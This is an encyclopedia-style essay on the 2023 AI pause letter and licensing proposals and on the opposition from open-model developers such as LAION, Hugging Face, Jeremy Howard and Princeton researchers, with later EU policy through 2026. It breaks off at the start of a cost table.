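# Open-source AI developers' opposition to the 2023 pause and licensing proposals

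## The 2023 pause letter and the proposals to license AI models

In the spring and summer of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two plans for restraining advanced artificial intelligence came before the American public. One, an open letter, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The other, which company leaders, researchers and senators put forward in several versions, would have required developers to get a government license before training or releasing certain models. Many developers of openly shared AI systems opposed both plans. How far either plan would have affected them depends on where it set its threshold, which developers had models above that threshold, and what happens to a model once its developer has released it openly.

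### Open and closed models

The AI models in dispute consist of weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model produces text or pictures well. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and can also change its behavior by training it a little further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a closed model because OpenAI kept its weights private and let customers use it only through OpenAI's own service and Microsoft's. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. An open-source model also comes with its code and training data, or with enough information about them for outsiders to study and rebuild it. In 2023 people often said "open source" when they meant only the weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), one of the licensing proposals,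 used the term for any model freely available online, even under a license that restricts its uses.

The owner of a closed model can watch how customers use it, add safeguards after release, cut off an abuser or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses these controls on release, because every download is a complete working copy that its holder can pass on. Meta lost control of LLaMA, a language model it announced in late February 2023, even though it gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within about a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

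By then open developers had already released several capable models, though no open model that spring matched GPT-4. In July 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of volunteer researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a language model trained on a public supercomputer in France. It had 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. A month later the company Stability AI and its academic partners released Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions and runs on a good home computer. Others built on LLaMA after it leaked. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to fine-tune it on answers from an OpenAI model so that it would imitate ChatGPT. They soon took the result, Alpaca, offline over cost and safety, but left the code and instructions for making it public. Anderljung and colleagues add that later research suggests such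 imitations fall short of the larger model.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The institute is a non-profit organization that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. It dated the letter 22 March 2023. When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter a week later, it had more than 1,100 signatures, including Elon Musk's, and it has since gathered more than 31,000.

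The letter's request bound nobody unless governments acted on it. It had no exemption for small, academic or open developers, but it did not affect nearly all of them, since hardly anyone outside a few companies could train a system more powerful than GPT-4. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute stressed that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of systems already on the market. The letter's weak point was the word "powerful", which it did not define by a test score or an amount of computation. In the FAQs the institute wrote of models "larger than GPT-4" instead, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so a rival laboratory that wanted to comply could only have guessed where the limit was.

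The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, checked by independent auditors and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". For the longer term, they asked for new regulatory authorities, oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content and "track model leaks", auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They did not ask for licensing, which the Future of Life Institute first called for by name in October 2023, in a joint letter with the youth organization Encode Justice.

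The letter argued that a pause was urgent because AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". The institute supported this claim with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper in which Microsoft researchers described early experiments with the same model. Both companies had a commercial stake in GPT-4. For the broader claim that such systems pose "profound risks to society and humanity", the institute listed twelve works, which varied in subject. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI concern machines that escape human control, while *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, concerns the harms of language models that already existed. The signatories also cited OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to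 agree to limit the growth of computation for new models, and replied: "We agree. That point is now."

### Supporting one plan and not the other

A pause temporarily stops a class of work for everyone, while a licensing regime lets those who meet its conditions continue indefinitely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for licenses and rejected the pause when he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he told Senator Josh Hawley that "the frame of the letter is wrong" and that what mattered was audits and safety standards that a model must pass, "not a calendar clock pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so a pause of the minimum length might have affected his company little.

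Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, told the same senators that he supported its spirit more than its exact terms. He now thought the halt should apply to deploying AI to a hundred million people without outside review. He favored licensing modeled on drug approval, in which developers would have to show that benefits outweigh harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might need a license. Senator Cory Booker dismissed the idea of a pause, saying, "Nobody's pausing."

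### Licenses, registration and compute thresholds

Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before acting, and the government can refuse or revoke it. Under registration, a developer must tell the government what it is doing but need not wait for an answer. Anderljung and colleagues place a third arrangement between the two, in which a supervisory authority sets binding standards and punishes violations afterwards.

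Regulators can require a license to deploy a model or to develop one. Drug regulation is mostly of the first kind, since a company may not sell a drug until it has passed testing. Anderljung and colleagues cite experimental aircraft as an example of the second kind, because in the United States they need a special certificate before anyone may test them. They give two main reasons for licensing development: thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies already use models internally and test them on outsiders before any formal launch. Open developers would need permission to publish a model's weights under the first kind of license, and to train the model at all under the second. In either case, officials have to decide before release, because revoking a license can make a company switch off a service but can't remove copies of weights that other people already hold.

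Any such rule needs a trigger, and the handiest is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Engineers estimate the total for a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The figure that Anderljung and colleagues mention as a possible first line is 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 180 times as much and perhaps more than anyone had then used for a model.

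Computation is attractive as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in tests of a model that already exists. But computation is only a proxy for ability. Better algorithms and data let later developers reach the same ability with less computation, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. If regulators keep lowering the threshold, it covers smaller and smaller developers.

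### The licensing proposals, May to September 2023

Altman's testimony came first. When Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the license. He also proposed safety tests before deployment and independent audits. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which models should need a license, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on a list of abilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time.

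According to Hendrix's transcript, Altman said that the new regime should not stop "our open source community", individual researchers or startups, and that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But he also said that smaller models could still cause great harm and that some rules might have to apply to them. When Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies, Altman saw danger in it but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer frontier developers to watch. Marcus warned at the same hearing that heavy rules might "keep out the little players", an early version of the charge of regulatory capture that open developers soon made.

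Six days later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international version of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee efforts to build systems far more capable than human experts. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computation, would have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment. Companies and open-source projects would be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". An open-source project that caught up with the frontier would lose this exemption, however it meant to share its work.

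Microsoft, which had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, endorsed Altman's call in the following days with a far more detailed plan. Its *Governing AI* proposed requiring licenses for developers that train or deploy a "highly capable" foundation model (a broadly trained model that others can adapt to many tasks) and for operators of the data centers where such models run. Developers would also have to give advance notice of large training runs, assess risks, and have inside and outside experts test the model before release. Microsoft preferred that a model's capabilities trigger these requirements, but was willing to start with a compute threshold until someone could define a capability threshold.

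Microsoft wrote that its proposal was meant to regulate a small number of very advanced models and not "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". It wanted highly capable models deployed for permitted uses, in licensed data centers, with monitoring after release, and it described the ease of moving weights across borders as a problem for regulators. The rule would not have covered BLOOM, but a developer who wanted to publish the weights of a competitor to GPT-4's successors would have had no obvious way to meet these conditions.

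*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper, is the most cautious of the proposals. It had 24 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and research institutes, though according to a note on the first page, not every author endorsed every claim. The paper focused on "frontier" models, foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Anderljung and colleagues recommended safety standards and registration and reporting requirements as basic building blocks, and treated licensing as one option for enforcement. They thought licenses were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and said that requiring them for the AI systems of 2023 could create excessive burdens.

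They exempted small developers only in that most would fall outside this definition, and they suggested subsidies to help the rest pay for compliance. They called open release potentially "an important public good" because it lowers costs and lets academics examine large models. For frontier models, though, they compared it to publishing a security flaw before the software's maker has had time to fix it, and thought it might be prudent to hold such models back until developers could show that deployment was safe. They also conceded that regulation can strengthen the large companies already in the lead, and said its designers should actively work against this.

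In September, Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the May hearing, published a one-page framework for an AI law that included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Hawley had told the witnesses in May that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and had suggested letting injured people sue instead. The framework included both licensing and liability. Within days, Microsoft supported the licensing regime and praised its "sensible balance" in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

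The senators proposed extending licensing to less capable models than the companies had suggested in the spring. Their framework applied to developers of sophisticated general-purpose models (its example was GPT-4) and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It had no compute threshold and no exemption for small or open developers. It also combined registration with licensing, since companies were to "register" with the oversight body and the conditions of a license were to include registering information about their models. On a plain reading, an open developer would have needed a license if its next model reached the level of GPT-4, although Altman had told the senators in May that models of that level did not need one.

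## Petition and open letter: LAION's call for public, open research

On 29 March 2023, a week after the date on the pause letter, the German non-profit association LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) asked governments for a public supercomputing center that would work on models like GPT-4 and publish them, nearly the opposite of what the letter requested. According to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*, LAION was set up in the summer of 2021 by founders from all over the world who work together remotely. It is best known for LAION-5B, a dataset of links to billions of captioned images on the web, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image models. Some of the links led to copyrighted or private pictures and, as researchers later found, to illegal ones.

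### What LAION asked for

In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) called on governments, especially those of the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, to set up a publicly funded international research facility. Their model was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the cost of its machines. The facility would have at least 100,000 accelerators, chips suited to AI training. Specialists in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and democratically elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it.

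The facility would release its models as open source and let researchers examine the training data. Schuhmann and colleagues stressed access to the data because people who can use a model only through a company's online interface cannot find out what data it was trained on. They also expected small companies and government offices to fine-tune the models for their own purposes while keeping control of the weights and their data.

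LAION wanted the proposed facility to include safety laboratories "with well-defined security levels", like those of biological research laboratories. There, recognized experts would carry out high-risk work under rules set by democratic institutions and design countermeasures to harmful developments. The petition did not include a budget, a timetable or a rule for dividing costs or votes among the governments. LAION stood to gain from the facility because it publishes open datasets and models. Jenia Jitsev, who co-wrote the petition, also led a laboratory at the public supercomputing center in Jülich.

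### The argument against slowing down

LAION agreed that GPT-4 was powerful, and Schuhmann and colleagues called technologies like it "too powerful and significant to be exclusively controlled by a select few". The signatories of the pause letter thought these systems were similarly powerful, but they concluded that laboratories should stop for a while, whereas LAION concluded that the public needed the same technology. LAION worried that universities, government agencies and whole nations were coming to depend on a few secretive companies. If GPT-4 was less powerful than both groups believed, there would be less reason to pause or to spend billions matching it, but much of LAION's complaint about dependence would still hold.

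Schuhmann and colleagues opposed slowing down because they predicted that companies or states would continue in secret and that public researchers would become less able to check whether advanced systems were safe. They offered no evidence for either prediction. The first is plausible, because the pause letter demanded a verifiable halt when no inspectorate could see what a company was training in its own data center. The second does not fit the letter well, since a halt to training above GPT-4's level would have left public researchers free to study existing models. This objection is stronger against a long moratorium or licenses for developing models, since either could have restricted LAION's own facility once it tried to go beyond GPT-4.

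LAION published this argument in two wordings, both dated 29 March 2023, and it is not clear which came first. *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the version on openPetition, calls slowing down a "misguided approach that might be detrimental" to both safety and progress. On its own site, LAION calls it "understandable but untenable" and writes that it "will be detrimental". The wording on LAION's site is more polite to people who wanted a pause but expresses more certainty that a pause would do harm.

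The openPetition version is also more combative about who is to blame. It names Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as holders of a technological monopoly, while the version on LAION's site refers only to large corporations. It warns that "obscure and potentially malicious" actors could make advances in secret, while the version on LAION's site calls them corporate or state actors. Both versions make the same demands.

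### What 100,000 chips could train

The petition has no figure for the size of model such a facility could train, so the following is the writer's own rough estimate. The newest Nvidia training chip of early 2023, the H100, could in ideal conditions do nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of the ideal rate, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. The time to reach 10²⁶ operations is then

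10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

which is about 29 days. With the previous generation of chips it would be about three months. The largest LLaMA model, at about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, would take less than four hours. A real run would be slower, because chips fail and a shared facility would rarely give all of them to one project.

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10²⁶ operations as a possible initial threshold for regulation. Within months of opening, LAION's facility could therefore have trained models at the scale that worried regulators. Microsoft's plan covered data centers as well as developers, so the facility itself might have needed a license.

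### Secure laboratories and open release

A high-security biological laboratory protects the public by keeping dangerous organisms inside, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. LAION's two demands are compatible only if the staff first test models in a closed laboratory and then publish only those that pass.

In the petition, Schuhmann and colleagues assigned to the safety laboratories the study of developments that "according to broad scientific consensus" would predictably do significant harm to society. Experts disagreed in the spring of 2023 about which developments met that description, and the petition did not specify what should happen to a model on which they were divided. Schuhmann and colleagues also wanted the laboratories' results to be available to society at large. Publishing most safety research is harmless, but a published method for removing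 a model's safeguards would help an attacker as much as a defender.

Alek Tarkowski's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (Open Future, 2023) addressed the argument that responsible development is incompatible with open models. Tarkowski thought LAION offered an alternative, in which the involvement of elected institutions ensures responsible use. These institutions could make the decision to publish a model more legitimate, and perhaps more careful, but they could do little about misuse afterwards. If they withheld the riskiest models, the facility would follow much the same policy as Anderljung and colleagues suggested for frontier models, except that a public body would make the decision.

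### Signatures and objections

The petition closed on 28 June 2023 with 3,627 signatures. The Decoder had reported a goal of 10,000. It is unclear whether LAION delivered it to a government, because openPetition states that the petitioner has not submitted it but also shows a submission date of 1 June 2023, four weeks before it closed.

openPetition published critics' comments beside the petition. Some critics feared that faster progress would end in catastrophe and thought it reckless to give everyone a powerful model. Others objected to LAION's use of artists' work without consent, or asked what data the facility would train on. A commenter who signed as Thomas Dietterich of Oregon, the name of a well-known machine-learning researcher there, supported the computing facility but not the petition's reasoning. The commenter wrote that large language models were too untruthful for most applications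 and that the petition "over-sells one specific AI approach".

### The letter to the European Parliament

On 28 April 2023 LAION published its next appeal, *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, with a summary, *A call to protect open-source AI in Europe*. The letter had a narrower target and more prominent backers than LAION's previous appeal. The Parliament was then working on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the draft was expected to impose new duties on developers of foundation models.

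In the letter, LAION welcomed regulation but warned against rules that treat every foundation model as high-risk. It argued that such rules could entrench the large owners of closed models and drive investment out of Europe. It also pointed out that people with no formal relationship to the original developer can inspect or modify an open model. This makes some duties, such as supervising users, hard for the publisher to carry out.

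LAION made three requests:

- The Act should make it reasonably possible to develop open models and, where appropriate, exempt them from rules intended for closed models that companies offer as a service.
- Its requirements should be proportional to risk, and Parliament should reconsider the term "general purpose AI", which LAION considered vague.
- The EU should establish large supercomputing facilities where researchers can study open foundation models.

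LAION used "open-source" in the strict sense, which includes the training data and code. In explaining its second request, it listed computing resources among the factors that determine a system's risk, so its position was compatible with a compute threshold. Under the third request, researchers at the public facilities would test the highest-risk systems in a "sandbox environment with robust security controls", cut off from the outside world. LAION again left it to "broad scientific consensus" to identify those systems, and did not say whether they could be published after testing.

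The backers were 27 individuals and two organizations: ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies. The individuals included Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented a type of neural network that was long the standard for language tasks; Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems; and Robin Rombach, a co-developer of Stable Diffusion. Most of the individuals were academics, who would have benefited from the public computers in the third request.

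### Open-source models in the final AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with an exemption for open models that covers part of what LAION wanted. Under Article 53, the provider of an open general-purpose model does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Act does not require the provider to release the training data, so a model can qualify without meeting LAION's own definition. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

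A model that poses "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act presumes this risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the estimate above. LAION's 100,000 chips could have passed that threshold in about three days. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. The provider does not need permission in advance, so this is registration with safety duties rather than licensing. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research, but a center that gave its models to businesses and government offices could hardly have relied on that exclusion.

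LAION got a qualified version of its first request and, with the two tiers of duties, something like its second. Lawmakers kept the term "general-purpose AI", however. Many other groups lobbied on the Act, so the similarities do not show that the letter had any influence.

### Public AI computing in Europe by 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, later called for a "CERN for AI". The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, developed the idea in *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from early 2025, and estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Like LAION, CFG wanted public control, but it did not share LAION's commitment to publishing everything, and it listed model weights among the valuable assets that the institution would have to protect.

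The EU's existing public program is much smaller. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* describes the program's "factories" as hubs that use the EU's shared supercomputers to develop generative AI models. The EU had 19 of them by July 2026. CFG calculated that the €400 million limit on computing spending at a single factory would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000.

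On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, the minimum LAION had named for its single international facility. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that about €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Each site would be roughly four times as powerful as the largest data center then running in the EU. The Commission wanted the sites to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). By 22 October the Commission had received no bids and had extended the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

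The gigafactories match LAION's plan in size more than in purpose. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private consortia will finance and operate them, while the public side commits in advance to buying computing time. The EU has so far committed €1 billion, which member states must at least match, and a further €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. The tender also allows large non-European cloud companies to be the main early customers. LAION had wanted public computers to escape dependence on such companies.

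Jitsev has continued to argue for building models in the public interest. In the Helmholtz Association's *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own*, he and the engineer Christian Cyron argue that Europe cannot rely on downloading open-weight models from the United States and China, because the developers can decide not to publish the next one and because nobody can properly assess a model's risks from its weights without knowing how it was trained.

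A plan closer to LAION's in form appeared on 2 December 2026, when seven countries, including France, Germany and Italy, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, describes a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment. It will be a non-profit with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). It is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

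EFAI's computing capacity is less certain. An AI-written summary, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), puts it at 100 million chip-hours a year. If correct, that is about 11,400 chips running continuously, roughly a ninth of the number LAION asked for in 2023.

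## Testimony and essays: Hugging Face and the case against licensing

Hugging Face, the company that coordinated the BLOOM project, runs a website where developers share open models and datasets. Two of its researchers criticized the pause letter within days of its publication, and in June 2023 its chief executive defended open models before Congress. Like LAION, they worried that a few companies had too much power over AI. But LAION had based its argument on how capable GPT-4 was, while Hugging Face's researchers thought the letter exaggerated what such models could do.

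### Luccioni and Mitchell on the pause letter

Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist who led Hugging Face's climate work, called the letter "essentially misdirection" in an interview for Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess* (2023). She thought its signatories were drawing attention to hypothetical powers and harms and proposing a vague, ineffective remedy. She wanted lawmakers to deal with existing harms, for example by making companies disclose more about a model's training data and abilities, or by restricting where and when people may use language models.

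Her colleague Margaret Mitchell had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which the letter cited as evidence of risk. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

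Mitchell and her co-authors Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major then published a joint statement. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. The research institute DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* summarized their position that people and corporations cause the harms by deploying automated systems, and that regulators should therefore focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

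Luccioni and Mitchell were therefore asking for different rules, and a duty to disclose training data would have suited open developers who already published theirs. But the appeal to present harms is an incomplete objection to the pause, because lawmakers can require disclosure now and still restrict more powerful systems later, unless they don't have time to do both.

### Delangue before Congress

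On 22 June 2023 Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, testified at a hearing on AI and the national interest. According to the official transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that openness spreads the economic gains from AI. He said that 15,000 companies, nonprofits and public bodies used Hugging Face to build AI features, and that they had shared more than 200,000 open models, 5,000 of them in the previous week. These models were usually small and specialized. He told Representative Ted Lieu that a bank's chatbot does not have to explain the meaning of life. A high compute threshold would have exempted such models, so their success is a weak argument against licensing only the largest ones.

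He also argued that outsiders can audit an open model and so counterbalance large private companies. Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, gave the example of watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in machine-written text. Researchers at the University of Maryland had developed a well-known method using OPT, an openly released language model from Meta. He also cited a Stanford study of how well developers complied with the draft EU AI Act. BigScience, the group behind BLOOM, scored above 75%, while many others, including Anthropic, scored below 25%. A higher score did not mean that a developer's model was harder to misuse.

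Delangue conceded in writing that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". His answer was "ethical openness", which combined documentation, community moderation and, for sensitive models, limits on who may download them. Such limits can slow a model's spread, but they had not prevented the leak of LLaMA.

Neither of Delangue's prepared statements addressed government licensing. When the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked how Congress could avoid stifling innovation, Delangue recommended regulating the final uses of AI in particular fields, as with software. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, then asked the witnesses to compare licensing with registration. She leaned toward registration because she doubted that Congress knew enough to design a license. Delangue did not answer, but Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard, replied that an onerous license would stop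 students from experimenting, and suggested that the number of people a product affects might trigger the requirement.

Delangue came closer to it after Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, spoke about open release. Matheny wanted companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and wanted the largest models tested before anyone published them, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". Delangue replied that secrecy slows down the United States more than China, which didn't address Matheny's point that published models can't be recalled. His evidence was also mostly about published research, such as the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, which he credited for America's lead. Publishing weights gives other people a finished model, which they would otherwise need money and skill to build from a published method.

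### Did companies exaggerate the danger to get licenses?

Critics of licensing often combined three claims: that its supporters exaggerated what AI could do, that incumbents did so deliberately to get rules that suited them, and that licensing would favor incumbents. The third claim could be true even if the other two were false.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in an online conversation soon after the pause letter that it exaggerated the danger. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023) summarized their view that the letter's premises about harm were "sensationalistic and unrealistic". They also thought that a pause would work only if governments enforced it, which would damage competition even more, and that six months would make little difference to progress over several decades. This last point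 also weakens their worry about lost innovation, since a delay too short to improve safety is probably too short to do lasting economic harm.

In May 2023, when AI executives endorsed a warning about human extinction, Luccioni told Vice that such warnings let companies like OpenAI "control the narrative" and divert attention from data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information they produce (*AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*). In October, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of extinction, which he called a "weapon for lobbyists", as quoted by Business Insider. He did not name the companies, Business Insider noted in a report on the dispute that followed.

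In *Keep Open Source Free!*, a letter from November, Ng (2023) now wrote that some nonprofits and individuals were exaggerating the risks too, and that one faction in the United States wanted to slow open source to keep it from the country's adversaries. He also reported that the senior American officials he spoke with were worried about disinformation, and that few of them thought extinction a realistic risk. If he read them correctly, warnings of extinction were not very persuasive in Washington.

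A company's motives matter when people have to take its word, and in 2023 outsiders knew little about how OpenAI had built GPT-4. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it stands to profit. At the June hearing, Matheny supported oversight while acknowledging that many AI firms were asking for it because it was good for their business, since customers trust products that somebody has tested.

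The charge also fits the pause letter badly, since the halt would have applied to OpenAI too, and Altman rejected it. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent academic researcher, explained why he had signed the letter. He wrote that it concerned "huge AI systems larger than GPT-4, not AI at large".

The objectors also had commercial interests. Hugging Face's business grows when developers share models. LeCun worked for Meta, which released models to compete with OpenAI and Google, and Ng's company AI Fund invested in startups that build on other people's models. Shahin Farshchi, another witness at the June hearing, warned Congress about the dominance of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. He was a partner at Lux Capital, which had led Hugging Face's latest funding round. These interests do not refute their arguments, just as OpenAI's do not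 refute its warnings.

### Howard's argument from very powerful AI

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, opposed licensing without assuming that anyone had exaggerated. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) began as a review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose authors had shown him a version before publication. He wrote that if progress in AI levels off, the paper's proposals would be unnecessary and might lead to some regulatory capture, but society could live with that. He was much more afraid of licensing if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

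He starts from the fact that a foundation model, like a computer or a pen, has almost unlimited uses. No developer can guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. A regulator who demands that guarantee must therefore keep the weights from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The company's staff still have the full model and can modify it, study its workings and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows.

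Howard argued that as AI became more powerful, full access would become more valuable, and other companies, states and criminals would try to get it. Some could train their own model, which he thought would cost about $100 million. Others could steal the weights or bribe an employee. He predicted that the rich and the unscrupulous would end up with full models, while everyone else would have the restricted service. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks of a technology tend to come from the people who control it.

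Howard wanted governments to regulate uses of AI, to require disclosure from anyone who connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and to secure that infrastructure directly. One of his examples was a benchtop DNA printer, which someone might use to make a dangerous pathogen. He thought wide access to powerful models would make this defensive work easier, because most people would use them to create and protect.

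This is a good argument against any regulator who promises perfect safety, but it is weaker against a rule that makes developers test for specific dangerous abilities, because a model can pass such a test without being harmless in every use. Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. Yet he expected weights to be easy to steal, and Anderljung and colleagues gave theft before release as a main reason to license development.

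The main question is whether open release helps defenders more than attackers. It often does with software, because many people look for flaws and can fix them quickly. But a single attacker with a pathogen could cause a disaster before anyone had secured all the DNA printers, which Howard himself called "a big job".

### Enforcement and falling costs

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, thought licensing would fail for a more practical reason. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they pointed out that malicious developers can ignore the requirement. Governments could make data centers report large training runs, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $100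 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

Kapoor and Narayanan's other example was Falcon, then one of the best open language models. Its developers trained it on 384 graphics chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. Amazon rented such chips for $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, so the run would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They estimated less than $1 million because large customers usually pay less than the hourly rate.

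They acknowledged that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would "at most, buy a few years of time". Supporters of the pause letter had asked for six months, so a few years would have been a considerable success for them. The value of the delay depends on how governments and researchers use it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that licensing would concentrate the market and make some risks worse. If thousands of applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If many employers use the same model to screen applicants, it may reject the same person everywhere. They also expected licensed companies to gain influence over policy, because the companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand AI.

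A licensing rule could plausibly be both unenforceable and harmful to competition, because reputable startups and universities would obey it while criminals and foreign governments ignored it. This requires enforcement strong enough to stop the first group but too weak to stop the second. Researchers less concerned with competition raised another objection. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined the comparison with drug approval and found that a simple version of it would suit frontier AI poorly in several ways.

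### How a license could favor incumbents

Some licensing costs are no lower for small developers than for large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that tests, audits and lawyers cost $2 million per model. The table compares that sum with the cost of Falcon at the lowest hourly price, Howard's figure for GPT-4, and the cost of a run at the 10²⁶ threshold. Falcon took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations if its chips ran at 40% of their ideal speed, so a run at the threshold would be 400 times as big and cost about $320 million at the same price per operation.

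| Training run | Training cost | Increase from a $2 million license |
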